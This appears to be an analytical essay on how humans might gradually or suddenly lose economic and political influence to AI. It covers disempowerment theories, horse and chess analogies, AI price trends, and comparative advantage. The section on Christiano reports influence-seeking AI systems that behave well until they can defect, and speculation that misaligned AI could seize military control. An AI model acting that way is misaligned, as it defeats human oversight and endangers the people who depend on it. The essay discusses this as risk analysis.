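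Voters could still save the rule. There are as many of them as before, and the government can easily afford it, since its revenue has grown by about two thirds. The government has lost only its financial reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Mowshowitz puts less weight on taxes and more on what people can do if a government ignores them, which today includes striking, rebelling and refusing to do essential work. Oil states and the argument about AI known as the intelligence curse have some bearing on the separate question of whether votes alone would protect people.

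In this example, companies used AI because it was cheaper, and the government responded to the sources of its revenue. A company or country that insists on slower, more expensive human work loses business or influence to competitors. No AI system in the example sought power or disobeyed anyone, and Mowshowitz stresses that the systems need not revolt, collude or even misunderstand their instructions.

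A gradual loss of influence may still not take long. Kulveit and colleagues call the process gradual in comparison with an overnight takeover. Mowshowitz notes that the writer Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper, thought it could take perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz also notes that a researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away, although he expected human extinction to take ten to twenty because robots are hard to build. These guesses date from early 2025, and none comes from a model of how quickly institutions change.

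### Slow damage and a sudden shock

Other writers had already described ways to lose control without a single AI taking over, but they disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about what causes the damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) develops the accumulative kind of loss described earlier and contrasts it with a decisive one. In her version, a range of smaller AI harms builds up until a trigger causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

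Her example, set in 2040, is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust, economic instability and violations of rights. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made public argument almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices and network them for larger attacks. People cope with each problem for a while. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, unstable markets crash, and governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

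Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100, and unrepaired damage lowers this limit by 5 each year. A cyberattack of size 60 would cause a bad month in the first year, but the same attack would bring the society down after eight years, when the limit has fallen to 60. A decisive catastrophe would be a shock of several hundred, enough to destroy even a healthy society.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 spread from one region into a global emergency. The pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread quickly than that its damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. She suggests using simulations to test how AI harms reinforce one another, but leaves them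 to future work. Her scenario therefore illustrates how a collapse could happen without estimating how likely it is.

The biggest difference between Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment is what people would notice. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, life gets visibly worse, and AI-run institutions break down along with everything else. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, a society could run extremely well and still take no account of what people want. No shock is necessary, and many of the steps are improvements, such as cheaper goods and offices that answer letters faster.

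### What machines can measure

A year after arguing for a continuous takeoff, Paul Christiano described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Reducing the number of crimes people report is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. Trial and error works well on easily measured goals, and machine learning allows far more trials.

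At first this is useful, because the measurements roughly track what people care about. As the systems get better, the measurements stop doing so. A police force can lower its crime figures by discouraging complaints, and investors can grow rich on paper while advisers mislead them about how their money is being used. People notice some of these failures and improve the measurements, but eventually that work becomes too complicated for people, so machines take it over as well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and doubts that there would be any clear moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong.

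In the second part of Christiano's account, training favours AI systems that seek influence, because they behave well for as long as it helps them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They would make money for their owners and offer sensible advice. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

The slow drift can end in a sudden breakdown. Once society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together, influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack can then make a few of them stop behaving as intended, which disrupts others, and the failures spread. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he adds that it could also happen quietly. Generals might give an order one day, find that nothing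 happens, and discover that the system they would use to investigate does not respond either.

Some readers took Christiano to mean that people would lose influence without any use of force. A commenter on his post called this a misunderstanding, arguing that any effective army would be automated by that stage, so AI systems with the wrong goals could seize control by military means and people could not fight back even if they united. On this reading, the second part describes a takeover like those in the previous section, except that many systems carry it out and people have spent years installing them.

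Both parts assume that developers have not worked out how to make an AI system try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could be in trouble even if developers succeeded, because a perfectly obedient system can still make its operators' rivals, employees and fellow citizens unnecessary.

### A process that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, also looked for the danger outside any single system. His 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares competition to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

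His main example, the "production web", starts with software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They retire their human workers on generous terms and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and have no case against them under competition law that judges companies by whether consumers benefit.

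In Critch's second version, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules grow faster, and the strict ones relax theirs or lose importance. All three end with the machines using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive. Critch wants to show that fixing one company or one AI system may change who takes each step without changing the outcome.

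Critch writes mostly about production, and his account relies almost entirely on competition between companies. Kulveit and colleagues add that states and cultures would not step in to protect people, since they too have looked after people partly because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues are also less committed than Critch to a particular outcome. They consider extinction plausible, because keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land and energy, but they would consider a permanent loss of influence a catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

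| Account | What drives the loss | Must an AI seek power? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | No | People have no say, and may not survive |
| Accumulative risk | AI harms weaken society | No | A shock causes a collapse |
| Easily measured goals | AI pursues poor stand-ins for what people want | No | Society drifts, with no clear turning point |
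| Influence-seeking systems | Training favours systems that want influence | Yes | Automated systems fail together |
| Production web | Companies compete to produce more, faster | No | Machines use up what people need to live |

Two of the five endings are abrupt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives a small real example of a slow cause with a quick result. Traders handed their work to algorithms over many years. On 6 May 2010, one very large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Because the market rebounded, the crash is not evidence of permanent loss, but it happened without anyone having to build a much more capable trading program that week.

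The word "gradual" therefore describes a cause, people being replaced in one role after another, and the end could still be fast.

### If AI does what its users ask

Perhaps the most serious objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that AI that did what people wanted would help them prevent it. A shareholder could ask whether a company still served her interests, and a voter could ask which bills would weaken his vote. Both would get honest answers from AI advisers about as capable as those that companies and ministers use. Most people want to keep some influence, so they would ask for help keeping it. If everyone still lost it permanently, it seems that at least some AI systems must have been serving other ends, which is the ordinary problem of misaligned AI.

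Critics of Critch's production web argued that an automated chief executive that really served the shareholders could call the board together and explain that all the companies were heading for disaster. If food and oxygen were running short, it could buy some for the people it worked for, just as it bought electricity for the factories. The critics also objected that Critch describes the companies' real objectives as an opaque product of their early training, and that a company whose real objective differs from its owners' is misaligned in the usual sense.

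Critch replied that the board itself would have told the chief executive to stop consulting the board, because meetings take time and a company that holds them loses contracts to companies that don't. The executive might warn that without meetings it will understand the board's wishes less well, and the board might tell it to go ahead anyway. This could happen even if every board wished that all boards would slow down. In this version, the executive always follows its instructions but serves the owners a little less well each year.

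The critics also argued that looking after people is cheap. Suppose two companies can grow by up to 30% a year, and one spends 1% of what it would have reinvested on human welfare, which lowers its growth to 29.7%. After twenty years it is still about 95% as large as its rival. But if waiting for human decisions lowers its growth to 20%, it is only about a fifth as large after twenty years. The figures are invented, but they show how both sides may be right about different things, since competition could leave companies plenty of room to keep people comfortable but very little to keep them in charge.

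Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competition in their reply. They say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because people who resist handing over work and decisions lose out to people who don't. This is a collective action problem. Suppose that two companies each earn 10 while people make their decisions. If only one hands its decisions to AI, it earns 14 and the other earns 3. If both do, each earns 8. An honest adviser would tell each company to hand over its decisions, because it earns more by doing so whatever the other company does, but if both follow this advice, each earns 2 less than before.

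Proponents of the gradual view also question who the AI systems would be working for. Companies and governments develop and run most of them, and a system loyal to a ministry will help it get what it wants. If ministries have served the public partly because they needed the public's work, a loyal AI removes that reason and makes the ministry better at everything else it does. The objection usually assumes an adviser for every person, but the most capable systems may mostly advise organisations.

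Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer or operator wants, within reason, then humans can gradually lose influence even when AI is aligned. A stricter definition, on which an aligned system does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rules out that result only by definition. Few people mean the stricter definition when they say that a company has aligned its model.

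The reply shows that obedient AI would not be enough to solve the problem, but it is less convincing on whether the loss of influence would be permanent. Both companies in the example would gain from a binding agreement to keep people in charge, and capable AI could help them draft it and check that both complied. For the loss to become permanent, people with excellent advice would have to keep failing to reach such agreements until it was too late. Critch thinks this is likely without much more research on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain, and notes that competition law can forbid companies from making such deals. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He points out that people have not managed to agree on a pause in developing AI, and expects limits on its use to be far harder to agree on because many more people would have to comply.

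*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the slow pace of the process as a reason for optimism. It argues that most of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and can use AI to respond unless the AI is severely misaligned. Other critics expect society to resist as the losses become obvious. Waiting is reasonable for many slow problems, but this one weakens people's ability to respond by voting, striking, lobbying and arguing in public.

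Even people who have followed the dispute closely find it hard to say exactly what the two sides disagree about. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubted that everyone would get an AI representative, or thought that people would lose their influence even if everyone had one. The second claim is much stronger, and their argument about competition supports it only where agreements fail. The first requires little more than that people start out unequal. Someone with no savings and no job may have an honest AI adviser and still have nothing to bargain with.

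The objection also leaves room for most people to lose their influence. Its defenders tend to expect that some people, such as large shareholders, board members and heads of government, would watch their AI systems closely and so keep their power. That would refute the claim that every human loses control. But disempowerment is a loss by people in general, so it would include a society in which a few thousand owners and officials, like Kaczynski's tiny elite, ruled through loyal machines.

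## The case that steady progress makes people obsolete suddenly

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that people could become unnecessary without any AI seizing power, but expects it to happen much faster. In the essay *Horses* (December 2025), Jones argues that a technology can improve at a steady rate for decades and then overtake whatever it replaces within a few years. It is hard to tell from the steady rate when this will happen. Jones's examples are horses, chess grandmasters and part of his own job.

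### Twenty-five million horses

Steam engines date from about 1700. Jones estimates that engines improved by about 20% a decade for the next two centuries, and for more than a century this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

The long quiet period was real. While steam engines were improving, the number of horses and mules on American farms rose almost sixfold, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, according to *Horses and Mules*, a table of census counts from the US Department of Agriculture. But the same table shows that the number then fell much more slowly than Jones describes.

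| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 6.3 million (25%) |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 5.0 million (26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 6.3 million (45%) |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million (61%) |

The US equine population fell by nearly 90% between 1920 and 1960, when 3.1 million animals were left, according to Kilby (2007) in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. Between 1930 and 1950 it fell by 60%. The percentage declines grew because fewer animals remained each time, but the number lost was nearly constant, at roughly five or six million a decade. People also noticed the decline early. Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes' *The Horse Situation* discussed the "sharp decline since 1920" by the middle of that decade.

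Farmers stopped needing horses somewhat faster than these counts suggest, because a horse can live for 25 years and a farmer who bought a tractor could keep the old team without breeding a new one. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a survey in which about two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) treats the switch from horses to tractors as a decision about when to replace long-lived equipment, and concludes that it came far sooner than people had generally thought.

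Even so, tractors took decades to replace horses, because they did not become better at everything at once. Early models could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing it, and Olmstead and Rhode describe a long stage in which farms used both tractors and horses. Csorba found that in the late 1950s, a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually still could not afford a tractor. Southeast AgNet (2026), a farm news service, calls the transition gradual and notes that the number of tractors grew from 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954. A farmer might sell a team of horses in an afternoon, but some might do so thirty years after others. Horses had little to offer except pulling power, and comparative advantage did not keep them in use.

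### Grandmasters and chess programs

Chess gives a cleaner test because players and programs have ratings on a numerical scale, called Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula for the stronger player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Jones says the best programs gained about 50 points a year for forty years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the ratings between 1984 and 2018. It found mostly regular progress, with one notable jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. The table shows a player who starts 800 points ahead of a program that gains 50 points every year.

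| Year | Player's lead | Player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 99% |
| 8 | 400 | 91% |
| 12 | 200 | 76% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | −200 | 24% |
| 24 | −400 | 9% |
| 32 | −800 | 1% |

The player's score drops by eight percentage points in the first eight years and by 82 in the next sixteen, although the program improves no faster. A player who looked only at results would see little cause for concern until about halfway to parity.

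According to Jones, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. If computers gained 50 Elo points a year, that change would have taken about 15 years. A 90% score requires a lead of about 382 points and a 10% score means trailing by the same amount, so the computer would have to gain about 763 points. In ten years it would gain only 500, enough to take the grandmaster's score from about 81% to 19%.

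The jump in 2008 falls inside Jones's decade and could account for perhaps 150 to 200 of the missing 263 points. The figure for 2000 also looks too high. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Programs on ordinary computers were weaker than Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 256 specialised chips, but probably not so weak that every grandmaster would have beaten them nine times out of ten. If programs gained a steady 50 points a year, a grandmaster who scored 66% against them in 2000 would score 10% by 2010. "Grandmaster" also covers a range of several hundred points, and ratings that programs earn mostly against one another are only roughly comparable with human ones.

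A decline over fifteen years is fairly gradual. The player's score never falls by more than about seven percentage points a year, and the slow legislature in the earlier example, which needed eleven years to respond, would have had time to act. The abruptness comes from how people use the result. Somebody who wants the best available move has no reason to consult a grandmaster once a program is reliably stronger. This doesn't apply to spectators who pay to watch people play.

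### Four thousand questions a month

Jones was one of Anthropic's first researchers, and in 2024 much of his job was answering technical questions from new colleagues. He and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 a month. In December 2024, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, staff were getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Jones estimates that Claude costs a thousandth as much as he does.

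This example is the fastest of the three and the only one about modern AI. It also shows that growing demand for work doesn't always help the people who used to do it. Staff were asking more than seven times as many questions, but the number answered by people fell from 4,000 a month to about 800.

However, Anthropic is close to the easiest place for this to happen. Its staff knew Claude well and did not have to buy it, and a wrong answer to a colleague's technical question usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis or a faulty bridge. Jones also says that answering questions was only part of his job. In half a year, Claude took over a task that had taken up much of his time, but he still had a job.

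### What a thirteenfold fall in price does

Most employers also care about cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this price falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could get 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for 0.04 cents.

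Suppose that AI can do a task as well as a person but costs ten times the person's wage. To cost a tenth of the wage, it must become 100 times cheaper. At 13-fold a year, this takes

log 100 / log 13 ≈ 1.8 years

or about 21 months, and AI reaches the parity threshold about halfway through. An employer who had no reason to consider AI in one year's budget could have no financial reason to keep paying a person two budgets later.

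The same calculation weakens the comparison with horses. Engines that improved by 20% a decade would need about 250 years to become 100 times better. An engine that cost twice as much to run as a horse would need 38 years to match the horse's running cost. Tractors must therefore have succeeded partly because of new designs, such as those that could work among row crops, rather than steady improvement alone. Steady progress causes sudden obsolescence only if it is fast relative to the distance it has to cover.

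Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. Roodman and Bye find that the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance.

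In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined the prices that 86 providers posted for more than 3,000 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices roughly halved each year. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so their figures can differ and both be correct. An employer who wants adequate work at the lowest price should probably expect something closer to Roodman and Bye's figure.

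| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time to become 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75-fold | 13 months |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13-fold | 21 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after first reached | 4.7-fold | 3 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 6 years |

### From benchmark prices to jobs

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and newer models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. Their token use grew faster than token prices fell. If that continued, AI that cost ten times a person's wage for a task might never become competitive, however quickly benchmark prices fell.

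Checking AI's work adds another cost. Suppose a person does a job for $100, AI could do it for $1,000, and someone must then spend $30 worth of time checking the result. AI's price must now fall to $70 before it is worth using, which takes less than two months longer than falling to $100. But the total can never fall below $30. After 21 months the job costs about $40 instead of $10, and three quarters of that pays the person checking. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article similarly predicted that the price of finished, trustworthy work would fall much more slowly than the price of benchmark scores. Another asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors covering AI companies' losses, since a subsidized price could rise again.

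An AI system may also be unable to do the job well enough at any price. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's ordinary work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models scored 65%. In November 2026 Epoch tested newer models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks can mislead here because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks.

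Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Projections from benchmarks overestimated the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success in the companies' own work, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Both companies have strong reasons to use AI wherever it helps, so reluctance to adopt it is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

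This evidence shows that AI may be able to match a benchmark score cheaply years before it can replace the person who does the corresponding work. The shift from people to AI could still be fast once AI can do the job reliably.

### How sudden losses can add up to a gradual one

Even if each task passes from people to AI in a single day, the days for different tasks may be years apart. If the dates at which tasks reach parity follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s years, the middle 80% of tasks lie within about 1.28 standard deviations of the average date. The share of tasks at parity then takes about 2.6s years to rise from 10% to 90%.

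| s | Time from 10% to 90% of tasks | Share of tasks lost in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 68% |
| 2 years | 5 years | 20% |
| 5 years | 13 years | 8% |
| 10 years | 26 years | 4% |

The number of American farm horses fell below 90% of its 1920 level in about 1924 and was still slightly above 10% in 1960, which corresponds to an s of at least 14 years. Each replacement could therefore be sudden, as Jones argues, while the overall loss is gradual, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

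Jobs can disappear more abruptly than tasks. Suppose that a job consists of ten tasks with independent parity dates, and that an employer needs a person until AI can do all ten. If s is 10 years, a tenth of jobs have gone about 8 years after the average task reaches parity, when AI can already do 79% of all tasks. Ninety per cent of jobs have gone 15 years later, whereas the share of tasks AI can do takes 26 years to rise from 10% to 90%. AI could take over most of workers' tasks while almost all of them kept their jobs, and they could then lose those jobs in a shorter period. This is quite close to Jones's account of the horses. The effect is weaker if the tasks within a job tend to reach parity together, or if employers keep redesigning jobs around what AI cannot do.

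The value of s depends on how much tasks differ in the ability they require and on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. To use an invented figure, if the ability that tasks require had a standard deviation of 28 points on that index, s would be 2 years at the faster rate and nearly 5 at the slower one. If AI sped up its own development, s would shrink further.

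### One general system or many separate thresholds

The main reason to expect a small s is that the same AI system can do many kinds of work. Farmers needed different tractors for open fields and row crops, but the same Claude model can answer a programmer's question and draft a contract, and an upgrade can improve both abilities overnight. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which is useful mainly because abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI has also reported fast and consistent gains over one year in research-level mathematics, programming, visual understanding and common sense.

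Cost strengthens this argument. Suppose that AI is already a hundred times cheaper than people at some tasks and still ten times more expensive at others. If AI's costs fell 13-fold a year, it would match people's cost on the most expensive tasks in less than a year. Despite the thousandfold difference between tasks, less than three years would separate parity on the first tasks from parity on the last.

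*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on actual work. Experienced workers graded answers from 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. The study found that AI advances in a "rising tide" that lifts performance on most tasks at once, rather than in "crashing waves" that take models quickly from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

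This result supports both the gradual and the sudden view. Mertens and colleagues think AI is unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks from one year to the next, which would give governments time to prepare. But because AI is improving at nearly all the tasks in the study at the same time, few kinds of text-based work will be safe for long. Success rates are rising by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, slightly faster than a chess program's score rose at its steepest. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound.

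People who expect a large s can point out that the study left out purely physical work. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced less by 2030 than the digital parts, although it adds that digital progress would give companies strong incentives to close the gap. AI might reach parity with plumbers and translators decades apart, even if it did so for every kind of office work within a few years. Laws and habits also differ between trades, and can delay replacement long after AI is good enough and cheap enough.

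Tasks also differ in how much failure people will tolerate. One failure in ten might be acceptable for a first draft of an advertisement, while one in a hundred might still be too many for a drug dosage. In the study, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so going from one in ten to one in a hundred would take 3.3 halvings, or about 7 to 9 years. AI could therefore take most of a decade to become reliable enough for different kinds of text-based work, even if it improved at all of them at the same rate. Faster progress would shorten that period, and an easy way to catch AI's mistakes could shorten it much more.

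## The case that people stay relevant

Writers who expect people to stay relevant doubt that employers will, or can, replace people as soon as AI is cheap and reliable enough. If employers did, steady progress in AI could make many people obsolete within a few years. Some of these writers think institutions need decades to reorganise around a new technology. Others argue that AI cannot do certain tasks on which all the rest depend, that even a weaker party gains from trade, or that some customers want a person to do the work. Slow institutions would only delay people's replacement, whereas a lasting preference for human work could keep people employed however good AI became.

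### How long institutions take

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations still in control. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage separately limits how fast AI can spread, so their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

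In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Early factories had one huge steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam power but changed nothing else, and they gained little. The real benefit came from carrying power to wherever it was useful and rebuilding the factory around the assembly line, which also meant training and hiring people differently. That took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the same kind of reorganisation has not really started for AI, even in software.

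The two also distinguish between releasing a capability and people using it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, notes that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. One product update largely overcame the habit that had limited use. Rebuilding a hospital's procedures is harder than changing a default setting, but the example suggests that some barriers are much weaker than they look.

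Unreliability may be a more persistent barrier. Suppose an AI agent succeeds 70% of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, an employer can give it those tasks and keep people for the rest. If it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan says that ordinary benchmarks do not distinguish between these cases. His team measured consistency and related qualities separately in models released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

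An intelligence explosion would test this view severely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI are external, so an AI system cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, a new drug would still need trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation that will track progress towards self-improving AI. In the organisation's first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

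The result fits Narayanan's view that AI does best where success is easy to verify. He also said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere near the great feats of human scientific creativity. AI proofs of famous conjectures have since made that claim much harder to defend, although proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to verify.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better, since jobs will remain only if it doesn't. theahura sees no reason why any skill should stay out of reach, because a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. This argument leaves out timing. Someone working now could accept that AI will eventually cover every human skill and still expect a full career, if employers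 took forty years to reorganise.

The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. To electrify, factory owners had to tear out belts and gears that still worked. A company founded this year can organise itself around AI from the start, and if it charges much less than its older competitors, they may lose their customers before they finish reorganising.

### The last step that needs a person

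Slow adoption explains why employers might not use what AI can already do. According to the bottleneck argument, even an employer eager to use AI will need people as long as AI cannot do at least one essential step.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe knowledge work as a sandwich, with execution between deciding what to make and delivering a result for which someone is accountable. In software, execution means writing and debugging code. Narayanan puts this at perhaps a third of the work, so even instant coding would make an engineer only 1.5 times as productive. They argue that better models alone will not automate the outer layers.

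A bottleneck can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Economists call one version of this O-ring production. Michael Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because one bad seal makes a shuttle worthless however well everyone else has done their job.

Suppose a product takes ten steps and is worth $1,000 if all ten succeed and nothing otherwise. AI does nine of the steps, and a person does the tenth, succeeding 99% of the time. The table shows how much more the product is worth, on average, than if AI did the tenth step too.

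| AI's success rate on each of the other nine steps | AI's success rate on the person's step | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $35 |
| 99% | 90% | $82 |
| 99% | 98% | $9 |
| 99% | 99% | $0 |

When AI gets better at the other nine steps, the person's contribution more than doubles, because her care is no longer wasted on products that fail for some other reason. But her contribution almost disappears when AI gets better at her own step, even before it is quite as good as she is. From then on, she saves the company only the cost of running the AI. Her pay could therefore peak just before she loses her job, and high pay would also give AI developers a reason to work on her step next.

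This makes wages a poor warning signal. An economist who saw engineers' salaries rise while AI took over their coding might correctly conclude that AI complements engineers, but could tell little from those salaries about how long that would last.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Even if AI is better at every step of the work, comparative advantage gives people something to do as long as AI is in limited supply, because using AI for one job leaves less of it for others.

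A company has 100 hours of AI time a day and one employee, who works eight hours. It must answer 32 letters a day and wants to produce as many designs as possible.

| Output per hour | Letters | or designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 4 | 0.1 |

If an AI is five times as fast as a person at answering letters and a hundred times as fast at making designs, both can still gain from dividing the work. When the person answers all the letters, the AI can spend all its time on designs and produces 1,000 a day. Without her, it has to spend 1.6 hours on letters and produces 984. She therefore adds 16 designs a day, which would take her 160 hours to make herself.

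But the company can also get its letters answered by renting another 1.6 hours of AI time. If AI time costs $25 an hour, that is $40, so the company will not pay her more than $40 a day. If the price of AI time falls by 30% a year, so does the most she can earn.

| Years from now | Most the company would pay her per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 |
| 1 | $28.00 |
| 2 | $19.60 |
| 3 | $13.72 |
| 4 | $9.60 |
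| 5 | $6.72 |

Her comparative advantage has not changed. She is still relatively best at letters, and her work still frees the AI to make 16 more designs. But AI time has become so cheap that freeing it is hardly worth paying for. If its price fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate for the price of reaching a given benchmark score, her limit would be about $3 after one year.

She could look for other work, ideally whatever is most expensive for AI to do. That would raise the limit on her pay but not remove it. Employing a person also costs more than the wage. If her desk, her insurance and the time other people spend dealing with her cost the company $10 a day, by the fourth year the company would do better without her even if she worked for free. The principle guarantees some gain from trade only when trading costs nothing, and it never guarantees a wage someone can live on.

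Whether she could live on $6.72 a day depends on prices. Her day's work always buys up to 1.6 hours of AI time. If AI and robots made the prices of food, clothes and houses fall as fast as the price of AI time, she would be no poorer. Land is harder to make cheaper, because nobody can make more of it and data centres and solar farms need it too.

### Why people might not go the way of horses

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, argued that AI would not make human labour worthless. Readers objected that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something too. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he replies that people differ from horses in three ways.

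Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, by which he means that an engine was worth about the same number of horses at any job. AI, however, might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Even among people, he notes, workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes. When abilities differ this much, more AI lets people specialise and produce more.

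If AI is an imperfect substitute for workers, that protects them only while there are tasks it can't do. Tractors, too, were imperfect substitutes for horses until engineers designed ones that could work among row crops.

Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Farmers can drive tractors, and they still earn a living although food has become very cheap. He expects people to move up a level with each new technology, until everybody runs a research laboratory or a company staffed by AI. This depends on whether AI does better with a human boss. Workplaces can also change in ways that make people less useful. A horse is as strong as it was in 1900, but it would be less useful in a modern city, which has fast roads and nowhere to tie it up. A capable manager may get less done in a company where most of her colleagues are AI systems that settle questions among themselves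 in seconds.

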